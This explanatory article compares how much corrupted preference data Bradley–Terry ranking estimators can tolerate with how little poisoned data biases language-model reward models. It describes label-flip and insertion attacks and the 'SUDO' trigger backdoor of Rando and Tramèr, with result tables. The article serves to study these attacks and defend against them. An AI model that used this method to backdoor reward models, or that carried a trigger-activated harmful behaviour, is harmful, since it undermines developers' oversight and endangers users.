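# Why ranking theory tolerates heavy corruption while small poison rates bias language-model reward models

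## Preference comparisons, reward models and corrupted data

A preference comparison records that someone judged one of two options better than the other. Statisticians use these comparisons to rank chess players, sports teams and consumer products. Developers of language models have people mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use many thousands of these comparisons in training. Both uses rely on the same statistical model, and both are vulnerable to tampering because anyone who supplies comparisons can supply false ones.

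Ranking theory and experiments on language models give very different figures for how much tampering it takes to spoil the result. Theorems about ranking show that the true scores of a set of items can still be recovered when almost a quarter of the comparisons involving each item are false, or when nearly half of the voters are hostile. Researchers working on language models report that they skewed the outcome of training by corrupting between 0.3% and 5% of the comparisons.

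### Scores for a fixed list of items

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952; Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey what statisticians have proved about it since. Each item i has a positive strength γᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is its share of their combined strength:

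P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three quarters of the time. It is usually more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, uᵢ = log γᵢ, which can be any number, positive or negative. This is the item's score, and the same formula then reads

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Analysts therefore fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making all the scores sum to zero.

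A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 99 free parameters. This restriction means it cannot represent a cycle like rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. The same restriction lets the model use indirect evidence. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it gives a prediction for A against C even if nobody ever compared them.

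Indirect evidence about two items requires a chain of comparisons connecting them. Statisticians therefore draw the data as a comparison graph, with a point for every item and a line (an "edge") between any two items that someone has compared. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, the whole list cannot be ranked, because no comparison links the scores in one piece to the scores in the other.

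The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded outcomes most probable. With only two items, if A won 8 of 10 comparisons with B, the best-fitting lead for A is log(8/2), about 1.39, which gives A an 80% chance of winning.

### From items to a reward model

Nobody can keep a table of scores for everything a language model might write. There are far too many possible responses, and most of them never appear in the data. A reward model replaces the table with a function: a neural network r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula carries over with the network's outputs in place of the scores:

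P(y preferred to y′, given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

A reward model scores every text with the same function, so it also gives predictions for prompts and responses that no annotator has judged, as Fang and colleagues point out. Training on one comparison can also shift the scores of many other texts, because they all depend on the same network weights.

Developers fit the network by making the logistic loss small on average over the training comparisons. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator marked as preferred and y⁻ for the one the annotator rejected. The loss on one comparison is

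loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose a prompt asks how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, and the reward model scores a helpful response 2.0 and a curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the helpful response is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If the annotator preferred the helpful response and the label is correct, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the label is reversed, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70.

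The size of the correction also differs. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the size of that slope with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability the model assigned to the recorded outcome. This is 0.18 for the true label and 0.82 for the reversed one, so at this stage of training the false record has about four and a half times as much effect as the true one. The loss function would treat a correct label the same way if the model had given it an equally low probability.

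### From reward model to policy

A reward model only scores text. Developers use its scores to train a second model, called the policy, which users will talk to. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide it into four stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example conversations. Second, annotators compare pairs of responses that the model generates. Third, developers train a reward model on those comparisons. Fourth, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

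The most common algorithm for that last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A simpler alternative is Best-of-N, which Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used in *Best-of-Venom*. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses and kept the one with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned the policy on the selected responses, and ran this cycle three times. With either algorithm, the reward model scores the new responses instead of human annotators, so the policy can learn the reward model's errors.

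Direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes its name from the paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the separate reward model. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), training a reliable reward model is hard in itself and a poor one can do great damage to the policy, which is part of the method's appeal. The derivation, as in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), starts from the usual goal of RLHF: earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model π₀, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. A constant β sets how heavily drift counts. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward:

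π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model:

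P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻, given x) = σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

Developers can now minimise the negative logarithm of this probability directly over the policy's weights, without reinforcement learning. The comparisons play the same role as in RLHF, but a corrupted one affects the policy in one step instead of two.

### Ways to corrupt comparisons

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* that an attacker can insert, delete or flip a comparison. Unlike a numerical value, a comparison cannot be nudged slightly up or down. A flip moves the margin between two items by two, because it takes a win from one and gives it to the other, while an insertion or deletion moves it by one. If A beat B in 8 of 10 comparisons, four flips would put B ahead 6 to 4. Without flips, the attacker would have to insert seven wins for B, for a 9 to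 8 lead, or delete seven of A's wins, for a 2 to 1 lead.

In language-model data, a label flip swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" marks on a pair of responses but leaves the texts unchanged. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) defines this formally. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) allow their attacker only flips, reasoning that whoever organises the data collection typically fixes the texts in advance. Insertion gives an attacker more freedom, because the attacker also writes the text. Baumgärtner and colleagues inserted pairs designed to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. Deletion appears mostly in ranking theory. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, by Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), the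 adversary may remove edges from the comparison graph, add spurious ones, and rewrite the win rates on those that remain.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) counts corrupt voters instead of corrupt records. It divides voters into good ones, who vote as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and "Byzantine" ones, a term from computer science, who may vote however they like and may collude. Hostile annotators are a practical worry for language models because a few people often produce much of the data. Wu and colleagues mention an open safety dataset with about 330,000 question–answer pairs from 70 annotators. Four hostile annotators in such a group could poison nearly 6% of the data.

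Some attackers want a change that stays hidden until they call for it. In the scenario of Rando and Tramèr, a malicious annotator writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of the two responses as the better one. The secret word is a trigger: a word or feature in a prompt that switches on the behaviour the attacker trained in. The behaviour itself, which appears only when the trigger is present, is a backdoor. For an ordinary prompt p the attacker wants the reward model to keep its proper order,

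r(p, safe response) > r(p, harmful response)

and to reverse that order once the trigger follows the prompt:

r(p + trigger, safe response) < r(p + trigger, harmful response)

A developer who tests the reward model on ordinary prompts sees only the first inequality. Some attacks need no trigger, including those of Wu and colleagues, which aimed to raise or lower the score of particular outcomes, and the entity attacks of Baumgärtner and colleagues.

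### Random noise and deliberate adversaries

Contradictory records are normal in comparison data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an item whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's still loses 27% of their comparisons, and an estimator that accounts for these losses becomes more accurate as data accumulate. Human annotators also make errors, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes to difficult judgements, a shortage of experts, and systematic differences between annotators.

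Errors that strike at random do limited harm to a ranking. Suppose that each label has the same independent chance ε of coming out reversed, and that A truly beats B with probability p. A's recorded win rate is then

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.68. A's lead looks smaller than it is, but A stays ahead for any ε below one half, and more data make the order of the two items more certain. Systematic differences between annotators are a bigger problem because they may not average out.

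An adversary chooses which records to corrupt, and may look at them first. Agarwal and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all of the truthful data and the true scores before changing anything. They call sampling noise benign by comparison. In Datar and colleagues' model, Byzantine voters know the true scores, the good voters' votes, the comparison graph and the ranking algorithm. In experiments, Wu and colleagues tested attackers who know the whole dataset and the model's design, as well as attackers who see only some of the data or must guess the design.

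It makes sense for theorists to assume the adversary knows so much, because a guarantee that holds against an all-knowing adversary also holds against an ignorant one with the same powers over the data. In experiments, however, an attack is more worrying the less the attacker had to know.

### The breakdown point

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay sound when part of the data is bad. Its standard measure of tolerance is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The measurements 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 6. If someone replaces the 8 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 204.4 but the median stays at 6. A single false value can move the mean arbitrarily far in a sample of any size, so in large samples the mean's breakdown point is zero. Moving the median that far takes three false values out of five, since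 with only two it stays within the range of the original data. In large samples its breakdown point is one half. No estimator of this kind can do better, because once bad values outnumber good ones, no one can tell from the data which are which.

The definition of breakdown needs a small change for rankings, because an estimate of a length can go to infinity but a ranking can at worst be completely reversed. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to move the estimate by at least a stated distance. That distance can be the fraction of item pairs whose order changes.

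Each theorem on Bradley–Terry scores has a corruption threshold, the share of corrupted data up to which recovery is guaranteed under the theorem's assumptions. Researchers who test attacks on language models instead report a poison rate, the share of all training comparisons that the attacker added or altered, and the effect they measured. The table lists the main figures from the theorems and the experiments. The percentages are not directly comparable because they count different things (pairs per item, people, records in a training set).

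| Work | Figure | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 25% | Corrupted pairs among the pairs that involve any one item | Below this share the data determine the true scores, given a random comparison graph and unlimited comparisons per pair |
| Datar and colleagues | 50% | Hostile voters among all voters | Below this share an algorithm can approximate the true scores; from one half upwards no algorithm can do so reliably for all possible scores |
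| Wu and colleagues | 0.3% | Flipped labels among all training comparisons | 100% success in promoting or demoting one chosen response in the reward model |
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | Comparisons with a trigger and a reversed label, among all comparisons used to train the reward model | The reward model's accuracy at detecting harmful responses falls from 75% to 44% when the trigger is present |
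| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1–5% | Inserted pairs, relative to the size of the original dataset | The reward model favours responses with the target entity and sentiment in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons |

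## How much corruption ranking estimators can tolerate

The 25% threshold from Agarwal and colleagues is a share of item pairs, and they treat all data about a corrupted pair as worthless. The 50% threshold from Datar and colleagues is a share of people, whose false votes may be spread across every pair. Both thresholds are sharp, meaning that an adversary with a slightly larger share can defeat any method. Both also depend on assumptions about who compares what, and the 25% threshold in particular can drop almost to zero when those assumptions fail.

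### False labels that leave no trace

Agarwal and colleagues label each edge of the comparison graph with the fraction of comparisons between its two items that one of them won. Their all-knowing adversary may add, delete or relabel edges. To find out what is possible in principle, they let the number of honest comparisons per pair grow without limit, so that every untouched label equals the true win probability. This removes sampling noise and leaves only the problem of telling true labels from false ones.

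Their five-item example shows how hard that can be. The true strengths of items 1 to 5 are in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21, so item 5 is the best and item 1 the worst. The graph has seven edges, three of which connect items 1 and 2 to the rest. An adversary who wants to promote items 1 and 2 changes only the labels on those three edges.

| Edge | True chance that the lower-numbered item wins | Label after the attack |
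|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1–3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1–4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2–4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3–4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

All seven labels now fit the strengths 14 : 28 : 8 : 8 : 12 exactly. For instance, item 2 should beat item 4 with probability 28/(28 + 8) = 7/9. Item 2 now ranks first, item 1 rises from last to second, and item 5 falls from first to third. An analyst checking the Bradley–Terry model's fit to these data would find no error.

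The attack works because comparisons depend only on differences in score. On the logarithmic scale, the adversary has raised items 1 and 2 by log 3.5, or about 1.25, relative to items 3, 4 and 5. Score differences within each group are unchanged, so only the edges between the groups provide evidence of the shift, and the adversary controls all of them.

In graph theory, a cut is a division of the items into two groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the data determine the true scores if and only if they meet the cut-majority condition, which requires that the edges with true labels strictly outnumber the edges with corrupted ones across every cut.

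The condition is necessary because an adversary who can corrupt half of the edges across some cut can make the true scores impossible to distinguish from false ones. The adversary divides the crossing edges into two equal halves, picks one half at random, and relabels it to fit a shifted set of scores. Half of the crossing edges then fit the true scores, half fit the shifted ones, and every other edge in the graph fits both, so no estimator can do better than guess. In the five-item example, corrupting only two of the three crossing edges would have been enough, because the false strengths would then fit six of the seven labels and the true strengths only five.

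The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different sets of scores each fit a majority of the edges across every cut. Let two items share a group exactly when the two sets agree on the difference between their scores. There must be at least two groups, or the sets would be the same. Consider the cut that separates one group from all the other items. The two sets disagree on the score difference for every edge across this cut, so each edge's label can fit at most one of them. They can't both fit a majority of these edges, so at most one set of scores can pass the test at every cut.

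### Where the one-quarter threshold comes from

A list of n items has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 cuts, too many to check one by one. Agarwal and colleagues get a simpler rule by assuming that the compared pairs form an Erdős–Rényi random graph, where each pair of items has an edge independently with the same probability p. Each item then has about np edges. If p is at least a large enough multiple of (log n)/n, the number of edges across every cut stays close to its average.

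Take any group of s items that makes up no more than half of the list. About s(n − s)p edges lead out of it. If the adversary may corrupt at most a share q of each item's edges, then at most q · s · np corrupted edges touch the group. The true labels are sure to keep their majority across the cut when

q · s · np < ½ · s(n − s)p, which simplifies to q < (n − s) / 2n

The right-hand side is almost one half for a group of one item, and shrinks to one quarter as the group grows to half of the list. In an even split, half of each item's edges cross between the two groups, so an adversary can corrupt half of an item's crossing edges by corrupting a quarter of all its edges. With 1,000 items and 100 edges per item, about 50 of an item's edges cross an even split, so 26 false labels per item are enough to corrupt a majority of the crossing edges.

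The theorem assumes that the adversary corrupts at most a quarter of any one item's edges, which is stricter than a limit on the total. The graph in this example has 50,000 edges, and the attack on an even split requires false labels on slightly more than 12,500 of them, a quarter of the total. An adversary who only wants to misplace a single item needs a majority of that item's 100 edges, which takes 51 false labels, or 0.1% of the total. For a list of n items, the share is roughly 1/n. The assumption excludes this smaller attack, so the theorem gives no guarantee against an attacker who controls a small share of the whole dataset and can concentrate all of it in one place, as an attacker who targets only prompts with a trigger would.

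Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, argue more generally that recovery guarantees that restrict where and how much an adversary may alter the data cannot serve as a defence against attackers who do not obey those restrictions. This is a fair warning to practitioners, but it does not make the guarantees mathematically invalid. A platform could also partly enforce a per-item limit by choosing which pairs people compare.

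The randomness of the graph matters just as much. Suppose that 1,000 items fall into two groups of 500, such as the players in two separate leagues. Every pair within a group has been compared, but each item has been compared with only one item from the other group. The graph has 250,000 edges, of which only 500 connect the two groups. An adversary who relabels 251 of these can move one whole group up or down relative to the other. That is again about 0.1% of the edges, but no item has more than one false label among its 500 comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues describe the general case, in which corrupting a share of order 1/n of each item's comparisons is enough. No limit could be much stricter, because corrupting even one edge requires a share of that size.

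Sparse cuts of this kind are common in practice. Agarwal and colleagues looked for real data to test their method and found that two datasets from earlier ranking research, one of GIFs and one of YouTube videos, contained cuts where a single false edge breaks the majority condition. They instead used two datasets of complete rankings, from which they could build random comparison graphs.

Even truthful additions can undermine the guarantees of an estimator designed for evenly spread comparisons. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) study an adversary who starts from a random graph and may only add edges, all with honest outcomes. This adversary never violates the cut-majority condition, but the added edges make the graph lopsided. The proofs that ordinary maximum likelihood finds the best K items with as few comparisons as possible then no longer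 apply, and existing guarantees for arbitrary graphs could require up to n times as many comparisons as necessary. Yang and colleagues weight the edges unequally to restore the balance of a random graph, which brings the number of comparisons needed to within a factor of about log² n of the minimum.

### What an efficient algorithm can recover

The one-quarter threshold concerns identifiability, meaning that only one set of scores is compatible with the data and the limit on corruption. It does not provide a practical way to find those scores. Checking a proposed answer is quick, because on a random graph only the true scores fit clearly more than three quarters of every item's edges, but searching through all possible answers is slow.

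Agarwal and colleagues look for false labels by going around cycles in the graph. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that item i beats item j are γᵢ/γⱼ. If one multiplies the odds along a closed loop, every strength appears once above the line and once below it, so the product must be 1. In the five-item example, the loop from item 1 to 2 to 4 and back gives

½ × 1 × 2 = 1

If the adversary had changed only the label between items 1 and 4, the product would have been ½ × 1 × 4/7 = 2/7. Any product other than 1 proves that at least one of the loop's three labels is false. Once the adversary also changes the label between items 2 and 4, the product becomes ½ × 7/2 × 4/7 = 1, so a loop can be consistent even when some of its labels are false.

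The algorithm collects all inconsistent loops up to a certain length and gives every edge a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The scores on each inconsistent loop must add up to at least 1, since at least one of its edges must be false. The scores on any single item's edges must average no more than a small fraction, since the adversary can corrupt only a limited number of them. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds scores that satisfy these constraints. The algorithm then deletes the edges with the highest scores and applies an ordinary ranking method to the rest.

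The proof covers corruption of up to log d / (125 log n) of each item's edges, where n is the number of items and d is the average number of edges per item. This limit is higher for denser graphs because they contain shorter loops. But d cannot exceed n, so the guaranteed tolerance cannot exceed 1/125, or 0.8%. With 10,000 items and 100 edges per item, it is 0.4%. These percentages are close to the poison rates in language-model experiments, although the two measure different things. Much of the apparent gap between the two fields is therefore a gap within ranking theory, between what the data determine in principle and what a fast method can provably recover from them.

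The constant 125 was not carefully optimized in the proof, and the algorithm performs much better in tests than the constant suggests. Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 50 artificial items with 5% to 25% of each item's edges corrupted by an attack on an even split. Its error barely changed until the corruption became too heavy for the filter, whereas the errors of two standard methods rose steadily from the start. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether any efficient method can match the theoretical limit on every graph that satisfies the majority condition.

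### Hostile voters

If a single hostile vote counts as corrupting a pair, as it has so far, a small share of hostile voters can corrupt most pairs. When 2% of voters are hostile and 100 voters chosen at random judge each pair, about 87% of pairs contain at least one hostile vote. Yet on a typical pair, honest votes still outnumber hostile ones by 98 to 2. A theory that counts hostile voters instead of corrupted pairs can make use of those 98 votes. Datar and colleagues calculated what share of hostile voters the loop-checking algorithm provably tolerates if one hostile vote corrupts a pair. That share shrinks towards zero as the length of the list, n, grows, at a rate of 1/log n or faster.

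Some hostile voters do little harm. In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) assume that a share η of the votes is honest and that the rest come from people who invert their preferences. If honest voters prefer A to B with probability p, inverters do so with probability 1 − p. Their votes therefore distort A's recorded win rate exactly as random label errors at a rate of 1 − η would. An analyst who knows η can recover p by subtracting 1 − η from the recorded rate and dividing by 2η − 1. For example, if η = 0.8 and the recorded rate is 0.68, then p = 0.8.

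The price is a need for more data. The number of comparisons required to find the best K items grows in proportion to

n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ²)

where Δ is the gap in strength between the last item that belongs in the top K and the next one down, relative to the strongest item. If 40% of the votes are inverted, the analyst needs 25 times as many comparisons as with none, and at 49% the factor is 2,500. At exactly one half every comparison is a fair coin toss and the data contain no information. When η is unknown, the method of Suh and colleagues needs more still, because (2η − 1) and Δ then enter to the fourth power and a second factor of log n appears. They do not know whether this extra cost is avoidable.

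Datar and colleagues drop the assumption that hostile voters follow a known rule. They first examine Rank Centrality, a popular algorithm based on a random walk between items. The walk tends to move from each item to items that beat it, and an item's estimated strength is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. With honest voters, the estimates approach the true strengths as votes accumulate. But if hostile voters always choose the weaker item, the error on some lists, such as one where half the items are strong and half are weak, stays at least proportional to the hostile share. Collecting more votes does not help, because the same share of them is hostile. In a simulation with 200 items where 30% of voters used this strategy, the estimated ranking had almost no correlation with the true one.

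Datar and colleagues assume that a voter who sees the same pair again repeats the same answer. This is realistic, since people who prefer tea to coffee do not usually change their minds when asked again. It also makes the problem harder, because it rules out the natural defence of asking every voter about the same pair many times. If honest voters answered afresh each time, the share of times each one chose a given item would settle at the true probability, and the median across voters would be correct whenever most of them are honest. A single repeated answer cannot identify a hostile voter, because honest voters sometimes prefer the weaker item too.

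The algorithm therefore asks each voter to compare the same item with many rivals. For each item, it picks a group of voters at random and gives them all the same set of rivals. Suppose there are 20 rivals, all as good as the item. An honest voter will choose the item about 10 times, give or take two or three, so a voter who chooses it 20 times stands out. A hostile voter might favour the item against some rivals and oppose it against others, which would keep the total normal. To catch this, the algorithm repeats the check for every way of splitting the rivals into two sets, counting votes for the item as positive against one set and negative against the other.

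Each time, the algorithm treats the median total across voters as normal. As long as most voters are honest, the median stays close to what honest voting would produce. If too many voters have totals far from the median, the algorithm discards those voters and runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes. Some hostile voters remain, but their votes are similar enough to honest ones that they do little damage.

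The guarantee holds as long as fewer than half of the voters are hostile. The number of votes required per pair scales with the inverse square of the margin between the honest and hostile shares, so raising the hostile share from 10% to 40% multiplies the required votes by 16.

No algorithm can succeed when an adversary controls half of the voters. Suppose half of the voters vote according to one set of scores and the other half according to a very different set. The votes are the same whichever half is honest, so an algorithm has to return the same answer in both cases, and that answer cannot be close to both sets of scores. An adversary who controls more than half of the voters can create the same situation by having the surplus vote honestly.

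The 50% threshold applies to very long lists. Datar and colleagues point out that, with the constants used in the proof, the fast version of their filter discards no voters unless there are more than about 10²¹ items, so on any shorter list it gives the same result as Rank Centrality. For their experiments they loosened the cut-offs, and the filter then roughly halved Rank Centrality's error against the most effective of the four attacks they tried. This is good evidence that the idea works, but the experiments cover only four attacks, whereas the theorem covers all of them. The filter also requires a record of who cast each vote and some control over which pairs each voter sees, and most existing datasets offer neither.

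More recent methods for voters who differ in reliability do not fill this gap. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) does without the Bradley–Terry model and lets raters differ widely in reliability, but it assumes that every rater is more likely than not to order every pair correctly, which excludes hostile raters. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) estimates how sensitive each judge is, but explicitly warns that severe coordinated bias may distort the consensus and that the method cannot certify rankings when judges are adversarial.

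### Rankings that a few votes can reverse

Even accurate scores can give the wrong order, because a tiny error can swap two items whose scores are nearly the same. Goibert and colleagues study the order directly, in a setting where each voter submits a complete ranking. They focus on the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings on average. Disagreement between two rankings is the fraction of item pairs they put in opposite order.

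Their breakdown function has a precise definition. Let p be the distribution of honest rankings, T(p) the median ranking it produces, and δ a distance between 0 and 1. Then

ε*(δ) = the smallest ε for which some distribution q, with TV(p, q) ≤ ε, gives a median T(q) at distance δ or more from T(p)

TV stands for total variation distance, which here is the share of rankings an adversary would have to replace to turn p into q.

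In one example with four items, an adversary who changes less than 5% of the distribution can reverse more than half of the item pairs, because honest opinion was already closely divided. If 51% of voters prefer C to D, D moves ahead once slightly more than 1% of voters switch sides. A small change can turn the median ranking into its exact reverse when voters are almost indifferent among all the items, but only a large attack has any effect when nearly all of them submit the same ranking. If opinion concentrates on two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items, a small attack can swap those two, but the rest of the ranking is hard to change.

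This is compatible with a 50% threshold for hostile voters. Datar and colleagues bound the error in the scores using a filter and a model of how honest people vote, whereas Goibert and colleagues assume no model and add no protection to the median. When honest voters split 51 to 49, a small share of hostile voters can change the median, however good the estimator.

Goibert and colleagues suggest that rankings should allow ties. Their method merges neighbouring items when voters' preferences between them are close enough to even, so an adversary gains nothing by shifting those preferences slightly. Which items to tie is not always obvious. In one example, 52% of voters prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to D, yet 70% prefer B to D, so B and C could be tied, or C and D, but it would make little sense to tie all three. In their four-item tests, ties made rankings with near-equal items much harder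 to break and reduced accuracy very little, although tying every item would make a ranking useless as well as impossible to break.

More voters can also help. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) measures the breakdown function for two other voting rules, Borda, which uses average positions, and Copeland, which counts head-to-head wins. In simulations with 100 to 500 voters, the share of hostile votes needed to change the order of even one pair rose with the number of voters. Small electorates are noisier, so chance often brings a pair close to switching, and an attacker then needs a smaller share of the votes to switch it.

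An estimator can also protect each item's approximate position and give up on the exact order. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, assume that honest voters follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of items it orders differently from a central ranking. Even if up to 10% of voters submit whatever they like after seeing all the honest rankings, an efficient algorithm can estimate the central ranking with an error that depends on the hostile share and the spread of honest opinion, but does not grow with the number of items. The error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between each item's estimated and true positions. They note that a single outlying ranking can usually corrupt the maximum likelihood estimate badly.

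The smallest percentage in this literature comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous language models gave the better answer. Its public leaderboard uses ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated which votes had the most influence on the order of the leading models, removed them, and refitted the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or 3 in every 100,000, changed which model ranked first. Nobody had attacked the data, and the result depends on how close the leaders were. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller benchmark with expert annotators, were noticeably more robust.

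If the tolerance depends so heavily on the margin, it makes sense to calculate it separately for each claim. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many false records a claim that one model beats another can withstand. It measures how far the evidence for the claim exceeds what a statistical test would require, then divides the excess by the most evidence that one false record could supply. When the stronger model wins a fraction ½ + δ of the comparisons, each new record adds close to 2δ to the number of forged records the claim can withstand, or δ if the attacker can flip genuine ones. Over a long run, this agrees with simple arithmetic. A model that leads by 6,000 wins to 4,000 would be level if 2,000 of its wins were forgeries, or if 1,000 were flipped losses.

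The guarantee assumes no upper limit on the attacker's budget. It holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, even if the attacker watches the leaderboard and attacks when a contest is close. On real Chatbot Arena votes, the method found clearly separated models safe against about 2,000 forged votes. But when it had to certify every pair on the leaderboard at once, it could not certify that GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with no forged votes.

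The fraction of corruption that ranking estimators can tolerate depends on the unit being counted, the result being guaranteed and the assumptions behind that guarantee, so a percentage is meaningful only when all three are stated.

| Result | Unit of corruption | What it protects | Threshold | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, any graph | Compared pairs across each cut | All scores | Less than half across every cut | Unlimited honest comparisons per pair |
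| Agarwal and colleagues, random graph | Compared pairs per item | All scores | 25% | Chance decides which pairs people compare; unlimited honest comparisons per pair |
| Agarwal and colleagues, sparse cut | Compared pairs per item | All scores | A share of order 1/n is enough to defeat any method | Two dense groups with few comparisons between them |
| Agarwal and colleagues, efficient algorithm | Compared pairs per item | All scores, approximately | log d / (125 log n), at most 0.8% | Random graph |
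| Suh and colleagues | Votes from people who invert their preferences | The set of the best K items | Below 50% | Random graph; hostile voters follow a fixed rule; enough data for the gap at the K-th place |
| Datar and colleagues, Rank Centrality | Voters | All scores | Any constant share can leave a lasting error | Unfavourable true scores |
| Datar and colleagues, with filter | Voters | All scores, approximately | Below 50% | Random graph; known voter identities; each voter compares an item with many rivals; extremely long lists |
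| Liu and Moitra | Voters who submit full rankings | Approximate positions | Below 10% | Honest voters follow the Mallows model |
| Goibert and colleagues | Share of full rankings | The order of a stated fraction of pairs | Depends on the data; under 5% in a four-item example | Kemeny median without protection |
| Khosravi and Huo | Individual records | The order of one pair | A number that grows with the lead and the amount of data | No limit on the attacker's budget; a small chosen chance of error |

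## How little poison has biased reward models

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers produced strong targeted biases in language-model reward models with poison rates of 0.3% and 0.5%, or roughly 90 and 212 corrupted comparisons. Both times, the reward model still ranked ordinary responses about as well as before. Later attacks use subtler triggers and have extended to image generators, but their results don't suggest that attackers now need much more or much less poison.

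### Reversing a reward model's judgement after a trigger

Rando and Tramèr used a public dataset from Anthropic of about 42,500 comparisons, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two responses. They added their trigger, "SUDO", to a random sample of these comparisons and reversed the labels. They then trained reward models based on Meta's Llama 2 language models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

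They tested each reward model on about 2,200 comparisons held back from training, once as written and once with "SUDO" added to every prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model scored the safer response higher.

| Poison rate | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
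| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The lowest poison rate was 212 of 42,500 comparisons, or 0.5%, though one line of the paper prints it as 0.05%. The headline result, a fall from 75% to 44%, is roughly the average of the results for the two model sizes. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its starting level, even when a tenth of the training data was false.

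An accuracy of 44% is slightly worse than guessing but still some way short of full control. If the trigger reversed every judgement of a model that is normally right 73% of the time, its accuracy would drop to 27%. On that scale, 212 poisoned comparisons took the 7B model about two-thirds of the way to complete reversal, and a poison rate of 5% took it nearly all the way. Doubling the rate to 10% made little difference because there were almost no judgements left to reverse. As the poison rate rose, the reward model also put the harmful response further ahead when it erred.

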